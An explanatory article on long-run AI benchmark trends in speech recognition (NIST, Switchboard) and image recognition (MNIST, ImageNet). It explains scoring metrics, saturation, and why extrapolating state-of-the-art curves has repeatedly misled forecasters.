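# Long-run trends in speech, image and language recognition tests, and the difficulty of extrapolating them

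## What a benchmark curve measures

Speech recognition, image recognition and language understanding are branches of artificial intelligence (AI). Typical tasks are turning a recording into text, naming the object in a photograph, or answering a question about a paragraph. Since the late 1980s, researchers in these fields have measured progress mainly with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, so laboratories working years apart can test their systems on the same items and compare scores.

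A benchmark curve plots the best score at each date. On many well-known tests, error has fallen fast, often below that of people who took the same test. Forecasters use these curves to judge how quickly AI is improving and to guess how it will progress. Extrapolating the curves is difficult, and much of the difficulty comes from what a single point represents.

Benchmarks began as an answer to a funding problem. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, recount how early AI researchers promised translation or object recognition within months or years and fell far short. In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave students one summer to build "a significant portion of a visual system". Funding cuts followed, and DARPA, the US military's research agency, needed a way to tell whether the work it paid for was making progress. In the late 1980s it chose concrete tasks,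 with public data for building systems and unseen data for testing them. Speech recognition contests were held roughly every year. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, credit these contests with spreading good methods between laboratories, since everyone could see which ideas had reduced errors the year before.

### Test items and scoring rules

Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a benchmark as having four parts: a problem, a dataset split into a training set and a test set, a metric, and a public ranking of results. The metric is the rule that turns a system's answers into a score. In MNIST, a benchmark from 1998, the problem is to identify the handwritten digit in a small greyscale image, and the metric is accuracy, the share of test images the system gets right. Current methods reach about 99.87%, and researchers regard the test as more or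 less solved.

The split between training and test data matters because a system could otherwise earn a perfect score by storing the answers. In the ImageNet contest, which began in 2010, systems sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Entrants received labelled training images and unlabelled test images, and sent their guesses to a server for scoring (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*).

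Accuracy and error are two ways of writing the same count. If a test has $N$ items, and $d_i$ is 1 when the system gets item $i$ wrong and 0 when it gets it right, then

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i$$

and accuracy is 1 minus the error. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025) calls the choice of metric the most crucial part of benchmarking: if the metric is running time, the benchmark is a search for fast hardware or code, and if it is accuracy, a search for good predictions. Even among measures of correctness there is a lot of room.

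Each test image in ImageNet's classification task has a single label, because labelling every object in every photograph would have cost too much. A picture labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and a system cannot determine which one was labelled. The organisers therefore let each system submit five guesses per image. Top-5 error is the share of images whose correct label is not among the five guesses.

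Top-5 scoring fixes the strawberry problem but creates a stranger one. Freiesleben and Zezulka give the example of a photograph labelled "miniature schnauzer". A system that answers miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan gets full marks, while one that answers standard schnauzer, giant schnauzer, mailbox, street sign and Irish terrier gets none, though all five of its answers are plausible for a dog sitting on a street. Such oddities affect the scores more than the rankings. Russakovsky and colleagues also tried counting only the first guess, and a rule that penalized confusing two breeds of dog less than confusing a dog with a container ship. Both put the entries in the same order as top-5 error did.

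Speech needs another rule, because a transcript can have too many words or too few. The scorer lines up the system's output with a human reference transcript and counts the words wrongly substituted ($S$), dropped ($D$) and added ($I$). With $N$ words in the reference,

$$\text{word error rate} = 100 \times \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Jurafsky and Martin score a sentence from CallHome, a collection of phone calls mostly between family and close friends. The speaker's thirteen words were "i um the phone is i left the portable phone upstairs last night". The recogniser returned "i got it to the fullest i love to portable form of stores last ...".

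| | Words | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | i, the, i, portable, last, night | 6 |
| Substituted | um → to, is → fullest, left → love, the → to, phone → of, upstairs → stores | 6 |
| Dropped | phone (the first one) | 1 |
| Added | got, it, form | 3 |

Ten errors over thirteen reference words give an error rate of 76.9%. The rate can exceed 100% because added words count as errors. A system that returns no words scores exactly 100%, and some systems that attempt the task can score higher, which is worse.

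Small scoring decisions can change the error rate. Laboratories usually tidy the text before scoring, for instance by removing "um" and "uh" or by treating "I'm" and "I am" as the same. If the "um" is removed from the sentence above, the recogniser's first "to" no longer replaces anything, so it counts as an added word. There are still ten errors, but the sentence now has only twelve words, so the rate rises to 83.3% even though the recogniser hasn't changed. The scoring program of NIST, the US standards institute, also accepts alternative transcripts, so that "what are" and "what're" can both pass, and it can treat a mumbled "the" as optional, so that missing it doesn't count as an error.

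The standard formula also gives every word the same weight. *A text-to-text Alignment Algorithm* (2025) points out that gains often come from frequent words that carry little meaning, while the average hides more damaging errors in names and specialist terms. Jurafsky and Martin write that researchers mostly agree a weighted measure would be better, but have struggled to find one that suits every use.

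A speech recognition error rate depends even more on the choice of recordings than on the formula, so it is meaningful only for a named test. In the same textbook's figures for about 2023–24, leading systems got 1.4% of words wrong on clean audiobook recordings, 5.8% on phone calls between strangers, and 25.5% on dinner parties recorded with distant microphones.

### The best score at each date

A state-of-the-art curve plots the best published score on a benchmark at each date. It works like the list of world records for the mile: it never gets worse, and it leaves out every attempt that fell short. The holders of the record, though, need have little in common besides the test. *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026) writes a score as

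$$S(F; B, \Pi, T, C)$$

where $F$ is the method, $B$ the benchmark, $\Pi$ the test procedure, $T$ the way the developers tuned and selected their system, and $C$ the resources they could use. A state-of-the-art curve holds $B$ fixed and lets everything else vary. When error drops between two points, the cause may be a better idea, more training data, more computing power or a more generous procedure, and one cannot tell which from the curve.

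In the 2012 ImageNet contest, the winning team, from the University of Toronto, scored a top-5 error of 16.4% using only the contest's training images and 15.3% after adding images from the wider ImageNet collection. Both scores are valid, so anyone drawing a chart has to choose one. In 2014 the organisers opened separate tracks for systems trained on outside data. That year 36 teams submitted 123 entries, up from 24 teams the year before. More entries can improve the winning score even if the typical entry is no better, because the best of many attempts tends to beat the best of a few.

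Benchmarks sometimes change while keeping the same name. According to Russakovsky and colleagues, 321 ImageNet categories changed in 2011, when the organisers removed ones like "New Zealand beach" that are hard to locate within a picture. In 2012 they added 90 dog breeds to make the task harder. Only 639 categories appear in all five contests from 2010 to 2014, so a curve of the winning results compares scores on slightly different tests. For speech, NIST's *ASR Metrics* similarly warns that error rates from its test of searching spoken recordings are not directly comparable with those from its Hub-4 speech recognition test, because the transcripts, the selection of test material and the way words are matched all differ.

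### Floor, ceiling and human baseline

A score of 60% means little without knowing roughly what a perfect system would score and what random guessing would score, which is the floor. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) note in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* that the floor is 50% on a test with two equally common answers. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, five random guesses include the right one 0.5% of the time, so the floor for top-5 accuracy is 0.5%. An accuracy of 60% is therefore only slightly better than chance on the two-answer test but far better than chance on ImageNet.

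The ceiling is the highest score a perfect system could get. It is often below 100% because some reference answers are wrong or ambiguous, and a system that gives the true answer to a mislabelled item is marked wrong. Hardly anyone knows a given test's exact ceiling.

The human baseline, the human score against which researchers compare machines, usually lies between the floor and the ceiling. The best-known combined chart, in Our World in Data's *The brief history of artificial intelligence* (2022), puts this baseline at zero for every test. People are not perfect at these tasks. NIST measured a word error rate of 10.3% in the human-made closed captions of one of its speech collections. A careful transcriber with time to rewind would presumably do better, so "human level" depends on who is tested and under what conditions.

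Most benchmark curves eventually flatten, through either saturation or stagnation. In saturation, top systems score near the ceiling and the benchmark no longer separates them. In stagnation, improvement stops below the ceiling. Under the statistical definitions in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), the gaps between the leading systems are too small to tell from noise in both cases, but the scores are close to the ceiling only in saturation. Reaching the human baseline is neither saturation nor stagnation, because two systems can both beat the human score and still differ clearly from each other.

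Ott and colleagues note that a benchmark can stagnate because technical progress has stalled or because researchers have lost interest and stopped working on it. They also find benchmarks on which scores stay flat for a long time and then jump. All of these cases can look like the same flat line on a chart, but the differences matter greatly for forecasting. A saturated benchmark has no room left for improvement, while scores on a neglected one might rise quickly once a capable team works on it. Akhtar and colleagues concede that it is often hard to tell saturation from stagnation, since good estimates of the noise and the ceiling are rare.

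### From a rising score to a forecast

Forecasters put up with these problems because state-of-the-art curves are among the few numerical records of AI ability that span decades. Our World in Data also charts the computing power used to train AI systems, going back to 1950, but computing power is an input and does not measure what the systems could do. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* describes how people plot test scores over time and do arithmetic on them to look for speed-ups and turning points.

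The arithmetic tends to run together three claims:

- scores rose on this test;
- the underlying ability rose;
- the rise will continue at a known rate.

The rise in scores is close to a matter of record, after allowing for changes in data and procedure. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), for example, mostly limits its claims to scores. It reported a top-5 error of 4.94% on ImageNet, below the 5.1% that Russakovsky and colleagues had reported for humans. As far as its authors knew, this was the first published result to beat people on that contest. The paper added that the result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general. Part of the machine's advantage probably came from distinctions that most people cannot make, such as those among the 120 dog breeds in the data.

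Showing that the ability itself improved takes a longer argument, which Freiesleben and Zezulka divide into steps. The first generalises from the test items to new items of the same kind, which is safe if the test items were not used to build the system and are a large enough random sample. The next generalises to other tests of the same skill, and the last to the skill itself, which requires that the categories, pictures and metric together capture what people mean by recognising an image. They conclude that, for ImageNet, the argument supports rankings much better than scores. Systems that do better on ImageNet also tend to do better on other image tests, but their scores can drop sharply after even small changes in the pictures. It is therefore reasonable to say that machines got better at recognising images, but much less so that they now get about 5% of images wrong.

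Scores on a language test can rise without a matching improvement in language understanding. Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020) describes a benchmark, Stanford Natural Language Inference, that tests whether a system can tell if a statement is true given some context. A system can do well by looking at the statement alone. A higher score may therefore partly reflect a better grasp of how the test's writers phrased their statements.

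Predicting the rate of future progress also requires a scale on which equal steps mean equal gains. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark scores do not provide one. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but nobody would say 50% better. Scores can rank systems without measuring how far apart they are, and calculating a rate of progress requires those distances. A curve that slows as it nears 100% does not show that AI progress has slowed, because the scores have little room left to rise. The apparent rate also depends on when testing began. Our World in Data notes that progress in language understanding would look much slower if researchers had started testing it much earlier.

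Even on a good scale, progress might not be steady. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tracks the best score on an index that combines many benchmarks, and finds that the score grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as over the two years before. Extending the earlier trend would have predicted only a little more than half of the later growth. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* suggests that the acceleration may be partly an artefact of measurement, because people design new benchmarks around what current systems can almost do.

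## Speech recognition test results since 1988

Speech recognition has one of the longest test records in AI. NIST has run tests for US government speech programmes since 1987, and its best-known chart plots the lowest word error rate on each test from 1988 to 2009. *Babel*, Harper's briefing on a US intelligence research programme, reproduces the May 2009 version. The chart's vertical axis is logarithmic, so a fall from 40% to 20% takes up as much height as a fall from 4% to 2%. A band between 2% and 4% marks the error rate of human transcribers.

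The chart has a separate line for each kind of speech. *Measurements in Support of Research Accomplishments*, NIST's own account, explains that the managers who funded the research generally asked for a harder task once systems had clearly improved on the current one. As a result, error falls for a few years, the line ends, and another starts at a higher error rate.

### From ship queries to telephone calls

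The early tests used read speech. In Resource Management, people read out questions for a naval database, such as "Are there fourteen ships at sea", from a vocabulary of 1,000 words. Lippmann (1997), in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, reports that the error rate fell from roughly 20% to 3.6% in about four years. For the 3.6% result, developers gave the system a list of which words could follow which, so that it had to choose among about 60 words at each point instead of 1,000. Without the list, the error rate was 17%.

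From about 1992, the speakers in the tests read sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and other business publications, with vocabularies of 5,000 words and later 20,000 or more. The best system of 1994 got 7.2% of the words wrong, according to *Speech Recognition*, a mid-1990s survey by Zue, Cole and Ward. Lippmann gives 6.6% for the best system of 1995, with a microphone close to the speaker's mouth. With a cheap microphone, the same system got about 24% wrong.

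Broadcast news added music, background noise and people talking without a script. In a 1995 pilot on the radio programme *Marketplace*, the best system had an error rate of 27%. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reports that the best error rates on the full test were 16.2% in 1997 and 13.5% in 1998. The 13.5% came from an IBM system in a category with no limit on computing. Its processing time was about 2,000 times the length of the recording, or nearly twelve weeks for an hour of news. Among systems limited to ten times the length of the recording, the best error rate was 16.1%.

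Telephone conversation was much harder to recognize. For the Switchboard collection, researchers paired strangers and gave them a topic, such as credit cards. Lippmann reports error rates near 67% in early work and roughly 40% by 1996. NIST (2000) reports a 25.4% error rate for the best single system, from Cambridge University, on a March 2000 test that combined Switchboard and CallHome calls.

Poor phone lines were one difficulty, and the way people speak in conversation was another. In an experiment that Lippmann describes, people held Switchboard-like conversations and later read out transcripts of what they had said. A recogniser got 52.6% of the words wrong in the conversations and 28.8% wrong in the readings.

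| Kind of speech | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Read questions to a naval database | about 20% (late 1980s) | 3.6% (1991) |
| Read business news | 7.2% (1994) | 6.6% (1995) |
| Radio and television news | 27% (1995) | 13.5% (1998) |
| Telephone conversation | 67% (about 1994) | 25.4% (2000) |

Only the first row compares scores on much the same task, because NIST kept changing the recordings in the others. Zue and colleagues nonetheless stated as a general rule that word error rates were halving every two years. The error rate on Resource Management halved faster, about every 20 months. The broadcast news error rate fell more slowly, by a sixth between 1997 and 1998, and would take almost four years to halve at that pace.

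### Levinson's objection

Researchers in the 1990s already disagreed about whether such gains would lead to human performance. *Speech Recognition Technology* (Levinson, 1995) recounts a colloquium at which Levinson asked the speakers how their best laboratory systems compared with people. The speakers and many participants answered that error rates were only about ten times too high. They also expected the systems that eventually matched people to closely resemble the existing ones.

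Nearly all the existing speech recognisers used hidden Markov models. Such a recogniser cuts the recording into slices of 10 to 20 milliseconds and estimates how well each slice fits each sound of the language. It combines those estimates with a language model, which records how likely words are to follow one another, and searches for the most probable word sequence. Most progress came from better estimates and more data within this scheme.

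Levinson thought the scheme itself was wrong, and compared it to astronomy before Newton. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre could predict the positions of the planets very well by adding circles to circles, and for a time they did so better than their rivals, but they could not explain what moved the planets. Levinson thought that turning sound into words was like predicting positions, and that the field lacked a theory of meaning. On this view, a system that could extract the meaning would get the words as a by-product.

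Levinson also doubted some participants' suggestion that machines were nearly as good as people on a standard test of air travel enquiries, and added that the test bore little resemblance to ordinary talk because researchers had shaped it around what their systems could do. Levinson repeated the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's warning that a person who climbs a tree to reach the moon makes steady progress until the top of the tree. Levinson forecast that improvement would be painfully slow at first, but that human-level recognition would be everywhere in 40 to 50 years, or between about 2035 and 2045.

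### The plateau of the 2000s

By 2010, speech recognition seemed to have reached its limit. Fortner (2010) declared in an online essay, *Rest in Peas*, that it had died without anyone noticing. The main evidence was NIST's test history. Accuracy on conversational speech had stopped rising in 2001 at about 80%, while people could reach 98%, and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University who looked again in 2006 found no change. DARPA had moved its funding elsewhere, and none of the projects in Microsoft's speech group still aimed at human-level recognition. By Fortner's account, NIST had not tested conversational speech since 2002.

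Fortner thought that speech recognition had reached the limit of what it could do without linguistics. Its core methods dated from the 1950s and 1960s, and progress had come from faster computers and larger collections of text, which grew from a million words to the trillion words in Google's 2006 collection. Engineers had deliberately avoided linguistics, and an IBM researcher remarked that the system improved with every linguist he fired. More text improves guesses about common phrases, but people constantly say things that nobody has said before. The words that carry the meaning are often rare, and a recogniser that relies on probabilities replaces them with more common words that sound similar. Fortner concluded that speech recognition would first require artificial intelligence, which researchers had once hoped it would lead to.

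Some of the dates are wrong, which matters because scores were still improving. NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* lists tests on English telephone conversations in spring 2003 and autumn 2004. The best system had an error rate of 23.9% in the 2002 test and 20.4% in the 2003 test. A year later, an IBM system got 16.1% on the same 2003 recordings.

Two other groups, the American company BBN and the French laboratory LIMSI, worked together under the same DARPA programme. In *The 2004 BBN/LIMSI 20xRT English conversational telephone speech recognition system*, Prasad, Matsoukas and colleagues (2005) report an error rate of 13.5% on a test set that DARPA kept for measuring progress, a relative reduction of 22.8% from their system of the year before. In a fuller account, *Advances in Transcription of Broadcast News and Conversational Telephone Speech*, Matsoukas, Gauvain and colleagues report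 that error on telephone speech fell by 51% in total between 2002 and 2004, in the middle of the period that Fortner called flat.

The next years are largely missing from the record. NIST's evaluations from 2005 to 2009 covered meetings, and the telephone tests of 2002 to 2004 then went unused for more than a decade, according to *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017). Progress probably also stalled for several years. Saon and colleagues, an IBM team, recall error rates of 14% on Switchboard "just a few years ago", which is no better than the 13.5% of 2004, though the comparison is rough because the recordings differ.

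Roberto Pieraccini, chief technology officer of a company that built telephone speech systems, replied to Fortner in Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet*. He agreed that DARPA had cut some projects, but said this was because the attacks of 11 September 2001 had changed what funding agencies wanted. DARPA had since started a large programme to interpret foreign speech and text. He also said that a figure of 80% means nothing without context, since well-tuned telephone services got more than 90% of their callers' words right. He compared calling the field dead because it fell short of the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* to calling aeronautics dead because airliners cannot reach the moon. He added that "some smart kid from a university somewhere" would find a better method if people kept teaching the subject.

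### Switchboard after deep learning

The better method was deep learning, which means training neural networks with many layers. The results below are all from the Switchboard part of NIST's 2000 test, which contains about two hours of speech from 40 people.

| Year | System | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| early 2010s | leading systems | about 14% |
| 2015 | IBM | 8.0% |
| 2016 | IBM | 6.6% |
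| 2016 | Microsoft | 5.8% |
| 2017 | IBM | 5.5% |
| 2017 | Microsoft | 5.1% |
| 2021 | IBM | 4.3% |

Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, describe the Microsoft system behind the 5.8% error rate. Their title refers to a comparison with professional transcribers that IBM soon disputed. They credit their success to careful engineering of networks whose basic designs had long been known. Their results allow a rough breakdown of the gains. One network trained on 300 hours of calls, with a conventional language model based on counts of word sequences, had an error rate of 10.0%. Training it on 2,000 hours cut this to 8.6%, and adding neural language models cut it to 6.6%. Combining the output of many networks gave 5.8%.

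The credit each change gets depends on the order in which the changes are made. Still, no single invention accounts for the fall, and much of it looks like the incremental work that Levinson had thought would not be enough. Microsoft's recogniser kept the old framework, with hidden Markov states for the sounds and a search for the most probable words, but used neural networks to estimate the probabilities. The optimists at the colloquium were therefore right that the winning systems would resemble their own. Levinson correctly expected better versions of the existing estimates to fall short, but he was wrong that researchers would have to make meaning the central problem.

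Fortner and Pieraccini had disagreed about whether the old methods had reached their limit or funding had moved elsewhere. The old tests help with this question because IBM returned to them in 2017, after nobody had used them for a decade. Saon and colleagues used them as a check on Switchboard. They were worried because 36 of Switchboard's 40 test speakers also appear in the training data, some in as many as eight conversations, and neural networks are very good at memorising voices.

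| NIST telephone test | Best system at the time | IBM's 2017 system |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 (Switchboard and CallHome) | 25.4% | 7.9% |
| 2002 | 23.9% | 8.3% |
| 2003 | 20.4% | 8.0% |

The 7.9% is the average of IBM's 5.5% on Switchboard and 10.3% on CallHome, which have almost equal numbers of words. Saon and colleagues considered about 8% a more realistic measure of their system than the record 5.5%. These figures also depend on the scoring rules. On another old test, the error rate fell from 8.0% to 7.1% when the team deleted the full stops from abbreviations such as "T. V."

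The progress was real, and a shortage of recordings had not been holding it back. IBM's 2004 system learned from about 2,100 hours of speech and had an error rate of 16.1% on the 2003 test. The 2017 system halved that error rate with 1,975 hours. This supports Fortner's view that the old methods were close to their limit, though nobody can say how much another decade of funding would have improved them. Computing power made a large difference once there were methods that could use it, although Fortner thought it no longer mattered. One of IBM's networks took about 80 days to train on two graphics cards.

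Switchboard can measure little further progress. The 4.3% system's developers acknowledged tuning its settings on the test set, and some of the remaining errors are mistakes in the reference transcripts. *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved* (2017) argued that the technology still worked only for some people, most of the time. When Microsoft announced its 5.1% error rate, it listed noisy rooms with distant microphones, accents, and languages with little training data among the unsolved problems.

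Jurafsky and Martin's figures, in use in 2025 and 2026, cover speech ranging from clean audiobooks to dinner parties. Their 5.8% word error rate for phone calls between strangers is no better than Microsoft's result of 2016. Error rates differ much more between the easiest and hardest of these tests than they have fallen on any one of them in any recent year.

### Extending the line from different years

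Suppose a forecaster had extended the latest trend in telephone speech at four points in this history.

| Year of forecast | Trend | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | error of 50%, halving every two years | 5.8% by 2001 | 5.8% in 2016 |
| 2004 | 16.1% on the 2003 test, falling by a fifth each year | below 1% by 2017 | 8.0% |
| 2010 | stuck at about 20% | still about 20% in 2017 | about 8% |
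| 2017 | 8.0% to 5.1% in two years | 2.1% by 2021 | 4.3% |

The comparisons are only approximate where the recordings differ. A careful forecaster would also have allowed for progress to slow as accuracy neared its limit. That would have improved the forecast in the last row, but would have helped much less with the first two, where the error rate was still high when progress slowed. All three forecasts made while error rates were falling were too optimistic, and the one made during the plateau was too pessimistic. Neither the rapid gains of the early 1990s nor the flat years after 2004 were much use for predicting the following decade.

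Expert judgement was no more accurate. In the comments on Language Log's *Human parity in conversational speech recognition* (2016), the linguist Geoffrey Pullum recalled thinking in the 1980s that it would be 40 or 50 years before machines could transcribe connected speech, and that they would have to understand sentences first. He admitted he would have bet confidently against the 2016 result. Xuedong Huang, one of the Microsoft researchers behind it, wrote that he had not believed it would be possible that year.

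The method that ended the plateau was already known in the mid-1990s, when a survey by Zue and colleagues described recognisers that combined neural networks with hidden Markov models. Another commenter on the same page, Athanassios Protopapas, remembered saying in a 1996 job interview at BBN that he wanted to work on neural networks for speech. The chief engineers, who were interested only in hidden Markov models, almost laughed him out of the room. Test results at the time favoured hidden Markov models, and a chart of the best score at each date doesn't indicate which of the weaker methods will later overtake the leading one.

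## Image recognition test results since the 1990s

American banks were using neural networks to read cheques in the mid-1990s, when speech engineers were passing over the technology. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, a system by Yann LeCun, then at Bell Labs, at one point read more than a tenth of all cheques deposited in the United States. Machines were therefore already good at reading digits when MNIST, the best-known test of that skill, came out in 1998.

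### Handwritten digits

MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 28 pixels square. The weakest method its creators listed, a linear classifier that computes a weighted sum of pixel brightnesses, got 12% of the test digits wrong. Better methods had error rates below 1% from the start, and the table gives some of the lowest since.

| Year | Error | Digits wrong out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
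| 1998 | 0.8% | 80 |
| 2004 | 0.42% | 42 |
| 2011 | 0.27% | 27 |
| 2013 | 0.21% | 21 |
| 2020 | 0.09% | 9 |

The improvement on MNIST from 2011 to 2013 amounts to six more digits recognized correctly, which could easily be luck. Fashion-MNIST, released in 2017, keeps MNIST's format but replaces the digits, which had become too easy, with ten kinds of clothing.

Recognizing MNIST's digits was also easier than recognizing handwritten digits in general. The images came from two groups of writers, US Census Bureau staff and high-school students, and the students' writing was much harder to read. Systems trained only on the staff's digits misclassified less than 1% of other digits written by staff, but about 10% of those written by students. MNIST's creators included both groups in the training and test sets. This made comparisons of learning methods fairer, but the low error rates hold only for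 writing that resembles the training data.

Success with MNIST's handwritten digits did not carry over to photographs. LeCun and others tried neural networks on larger and more complex images, with poor results, and by 2008 most researchers had moved on to other methods. Anyone who extrapolated from MNIST to image recognition in general would have been far too optimistic about the following decade.

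### PASCAL VOC and finding objects

PASCAL VOC, an annual contest that began in 2005, tested systems on ordinary photographs. By 2010 it had about 20,000 photographs and 20 categories, such as bicycles, cats and sofas. In one task, systems only had to determine whether a category appeared in the picture. The harder task, detection, required them to draw a box around each object.

A detected box rarely matches the reference box exactly, so the scorer divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover together:

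$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{area}(A \cap B)}{\text{area}(A \cup B)}$$

The system's box counts as correct if its overlap with the reference box exceeds 50%. If both boxes are 10 units square and the system's box is 3 units too far to the left, they share 70 of the 130 square units they cover together, or 54%, and the system gets credit. At 4 units, the overlap is 43% and the system gets no credit.

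Systems also attach a confidence to each box. Including less confident boxes captures more objects but also adds more false alarms. Average precision summarizes this tradeoff as the area under a curve that plots precision (the share of boxes that are correct) against recall (the share of objects found). The overall score is the mean of average precision across categories. Because it reflects both precision and recall, a detection score of 40% doesn't mean that the system found 40% of the objects.

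The best detection score on the PASCAL VOC 2012 photographs was about 40% when the contests ended that year. A neural network called R-CNN reached 53% in late 2013, and another network reached 84% by the end of 2015. Both were first trained on the much larger ImageNet collection, so part of the gain came from another benchmark's training data.

### The ImageNet contest

A team led by Fei-Fei Li built ImageNet to provide pictures of every kind of object that people commonly encounter. The team started from a list of about 22,000 nouns and calculated that students would need more than 18 years to select and label the images, but paid workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site did it in two years. The full collection has 14 million images. The ImageNet contest used 1,000 of the categories, with about 1.2 million training images, 50,000 validation images for developers to check their systems on,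 and 100,000 test images.

Russakovsky and colleagues list the winners up to 2014. The organisers' closing slides, *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017), cover the remaining years. The detection column is for a separate ImageNet task with 200 categories, scored the same way as PASCAL VOC.

| Year | Winning top-5 error | Winning detection score | Entries, all tasks |
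|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | | 35 |
| 2011 | 25.8% | | 15 |
| 2012 | 16.4% | | 29 |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 23% | 81 |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 44% | 123 |
| 2015 | 3.6% | 62% | 157 |
| 2016 | 3.0% | 66% | 172 |
| 2017 | 2.3% | 73% | 115 |

The ImageNet contest seemed disappointing at first. The winners in 2010 and 2011 both used support-vector machines, a well-established method, on image features that people had designed by hand. Entries fell by more than half in the second year, and according to Understanding AI, Fei-Fei Li began to wonder whether the dataset was too hard for existing algorithms. The winning error rate fell by about a twelfth between the two years. If it had kept falling by the same proportion each year, it would have reached the 2017 winner's level in about 2038.

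The 2012 winner was AlexNet, a convolutional neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto. Such a network slides small filters across a picture to pick out simple patterns, which later layers combine into larger ones. The design was close to LeCun's from the 1990s, but AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million adjustable weights, while one of LeCun's networks had seven layers and 60,000 weights. Training a network of that size took ImageNet's pictures as well as graphics chips, which were built for video games but suited the arithmetic.

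*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports an error rate of 16.4% without extra images and 15.3% with them, and some charts show the lower figure. The team got 16.4% by averaging the predictions of five networks, and 15.3% by adding two more that had first been trained to classify the whole ImageNet release of autumn 2011. The gap of 1.1 percentage points is nearly as large as the whole improvement from 2015 to 2017, so a chart's last few years can look quite different if it mixes results with and without outside data.

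The best rival in 2012 had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. The organisers had changed some categories between the two years, so the Toronto team's comparison on the 2010 test images is more useful. The 2010 winner got 28.2% of those images wrong, the best method published since then 25.7%, and the team's network 17.0%. The new method was therefore much better, and an easier test does not explain the drop in 2012, but two earlier winners are too few to settle whether that year broke a trend.

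The winning error rate fell by 36% in 2012, when AlexNet won, and by even more in 2014 (43%) and 2015 (47%). The 2015 winner, a Microsoft network with 152 layers, had an error rate below the 5.1% measured for a practised person. Progress then slowed. Extrapolating the declines of 2014 and 2015 would have predicted an error rate of about 1.1% for 2017, half the actual figure.

The last gains were small but probably not due to chance. The classification data had not changed since 2012, according to the rules published by ImageNet (2017). The winning error rate fell by 0.7 percentage points in the final year, whereas chance moves an error rate near 3% by only about 0.1 points either way on a test of 100,000 images. By then, 29 of the 38 teams had error rates below 5%. ImageNet's *beyond ilsvrc* (2017), the notice for that summer's workshop, announced that the year's competitions would be the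 last.

The winning score in object detection rose by seven points in the same year that the winning classification result improved by less than one. Top-5 classification error alone would have made machine vision look nearly solved, when the best systems still scored only 73% at detecting objects.

### Counting only the first guess

Once top-5 error was near 2%, researchers turned to single-guess accuracy, also called top-1 accuracy, which had more room to improve. They mostly measured it on the 50,000 validation images, whose labels are public. The same system scores much worse under this stricter rule. On the 2010 test, the Toronto network missed 17.0% of images when allowed five guesses and 37.5% when allowed one.

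Single-guess accuracy on ImageNet rose from about 63% for AlexNet to 91% in 2021. The following year's best result was 0.1 percentage points higher, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023), an interview with a member of Stanford's AI Index committee. That gain amounts to 50 of the 50,000 test images, less than the variation expected from chance.

Wrong and incomplete labels keep the highest achievable score below 100%, so an accuracy of 91% leaves less room for improvement than it appears to. The single-guess curve probably flattened because of saturation. An earlier change to the scoring rule had kept the benchmark useful for a few more years.

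### Algorithms, computing power and data

A forecaster who wants to extend the ImageNet curve needs to know what was pushing it up. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, tried to separate three causes: better algorithms, more computing power and more training images. They collected roughly a hundred image recognition systems and fitted a formula for single-guess accuracy $P$. Leaving out random noise, it is

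$$P = \sigma(C) \times \sigma(D), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

$$C = a_0 + a_1(\text{year} - 2012) + a_2 \log(\text{computing power})$$

$$D = b_0 + b_1(\text{year} - 2012) + b_2 \log(\text{training images})$$

The function $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Because the formula multiplies the two parts, a shortage of either computing power or data limits accuracy even when the other is plentiful. The year terms represent improvements in algorithms. If a 2016 system is more accurate than a 2012 system with the same computing power and images, these terms account for the difference.

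As with Microsoft's speech recogniser, each cause's share of the credit depends on the order in which the changes are made. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore calculated the shares for all six orders and averaged them. In game theory, this average is called the Shapley value. The table shows some of their results.

| Older system | Newer system | Algorithms | Computing power | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
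| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | none |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-e | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Epoch AI, the research group behind the study, attributes about 45% of the overall gains to computing power, 45% to algorithms and 10% to data. These shares changed over time. Better algorithms account for most of the early gains, when everyone trained on the same 1.2 million images. Later systems relied more on larger budgets and on images from outside that set. This makes the trend harder to extrapolate, because steady improvement can depend on spending that cannot keep growing at the same rate.

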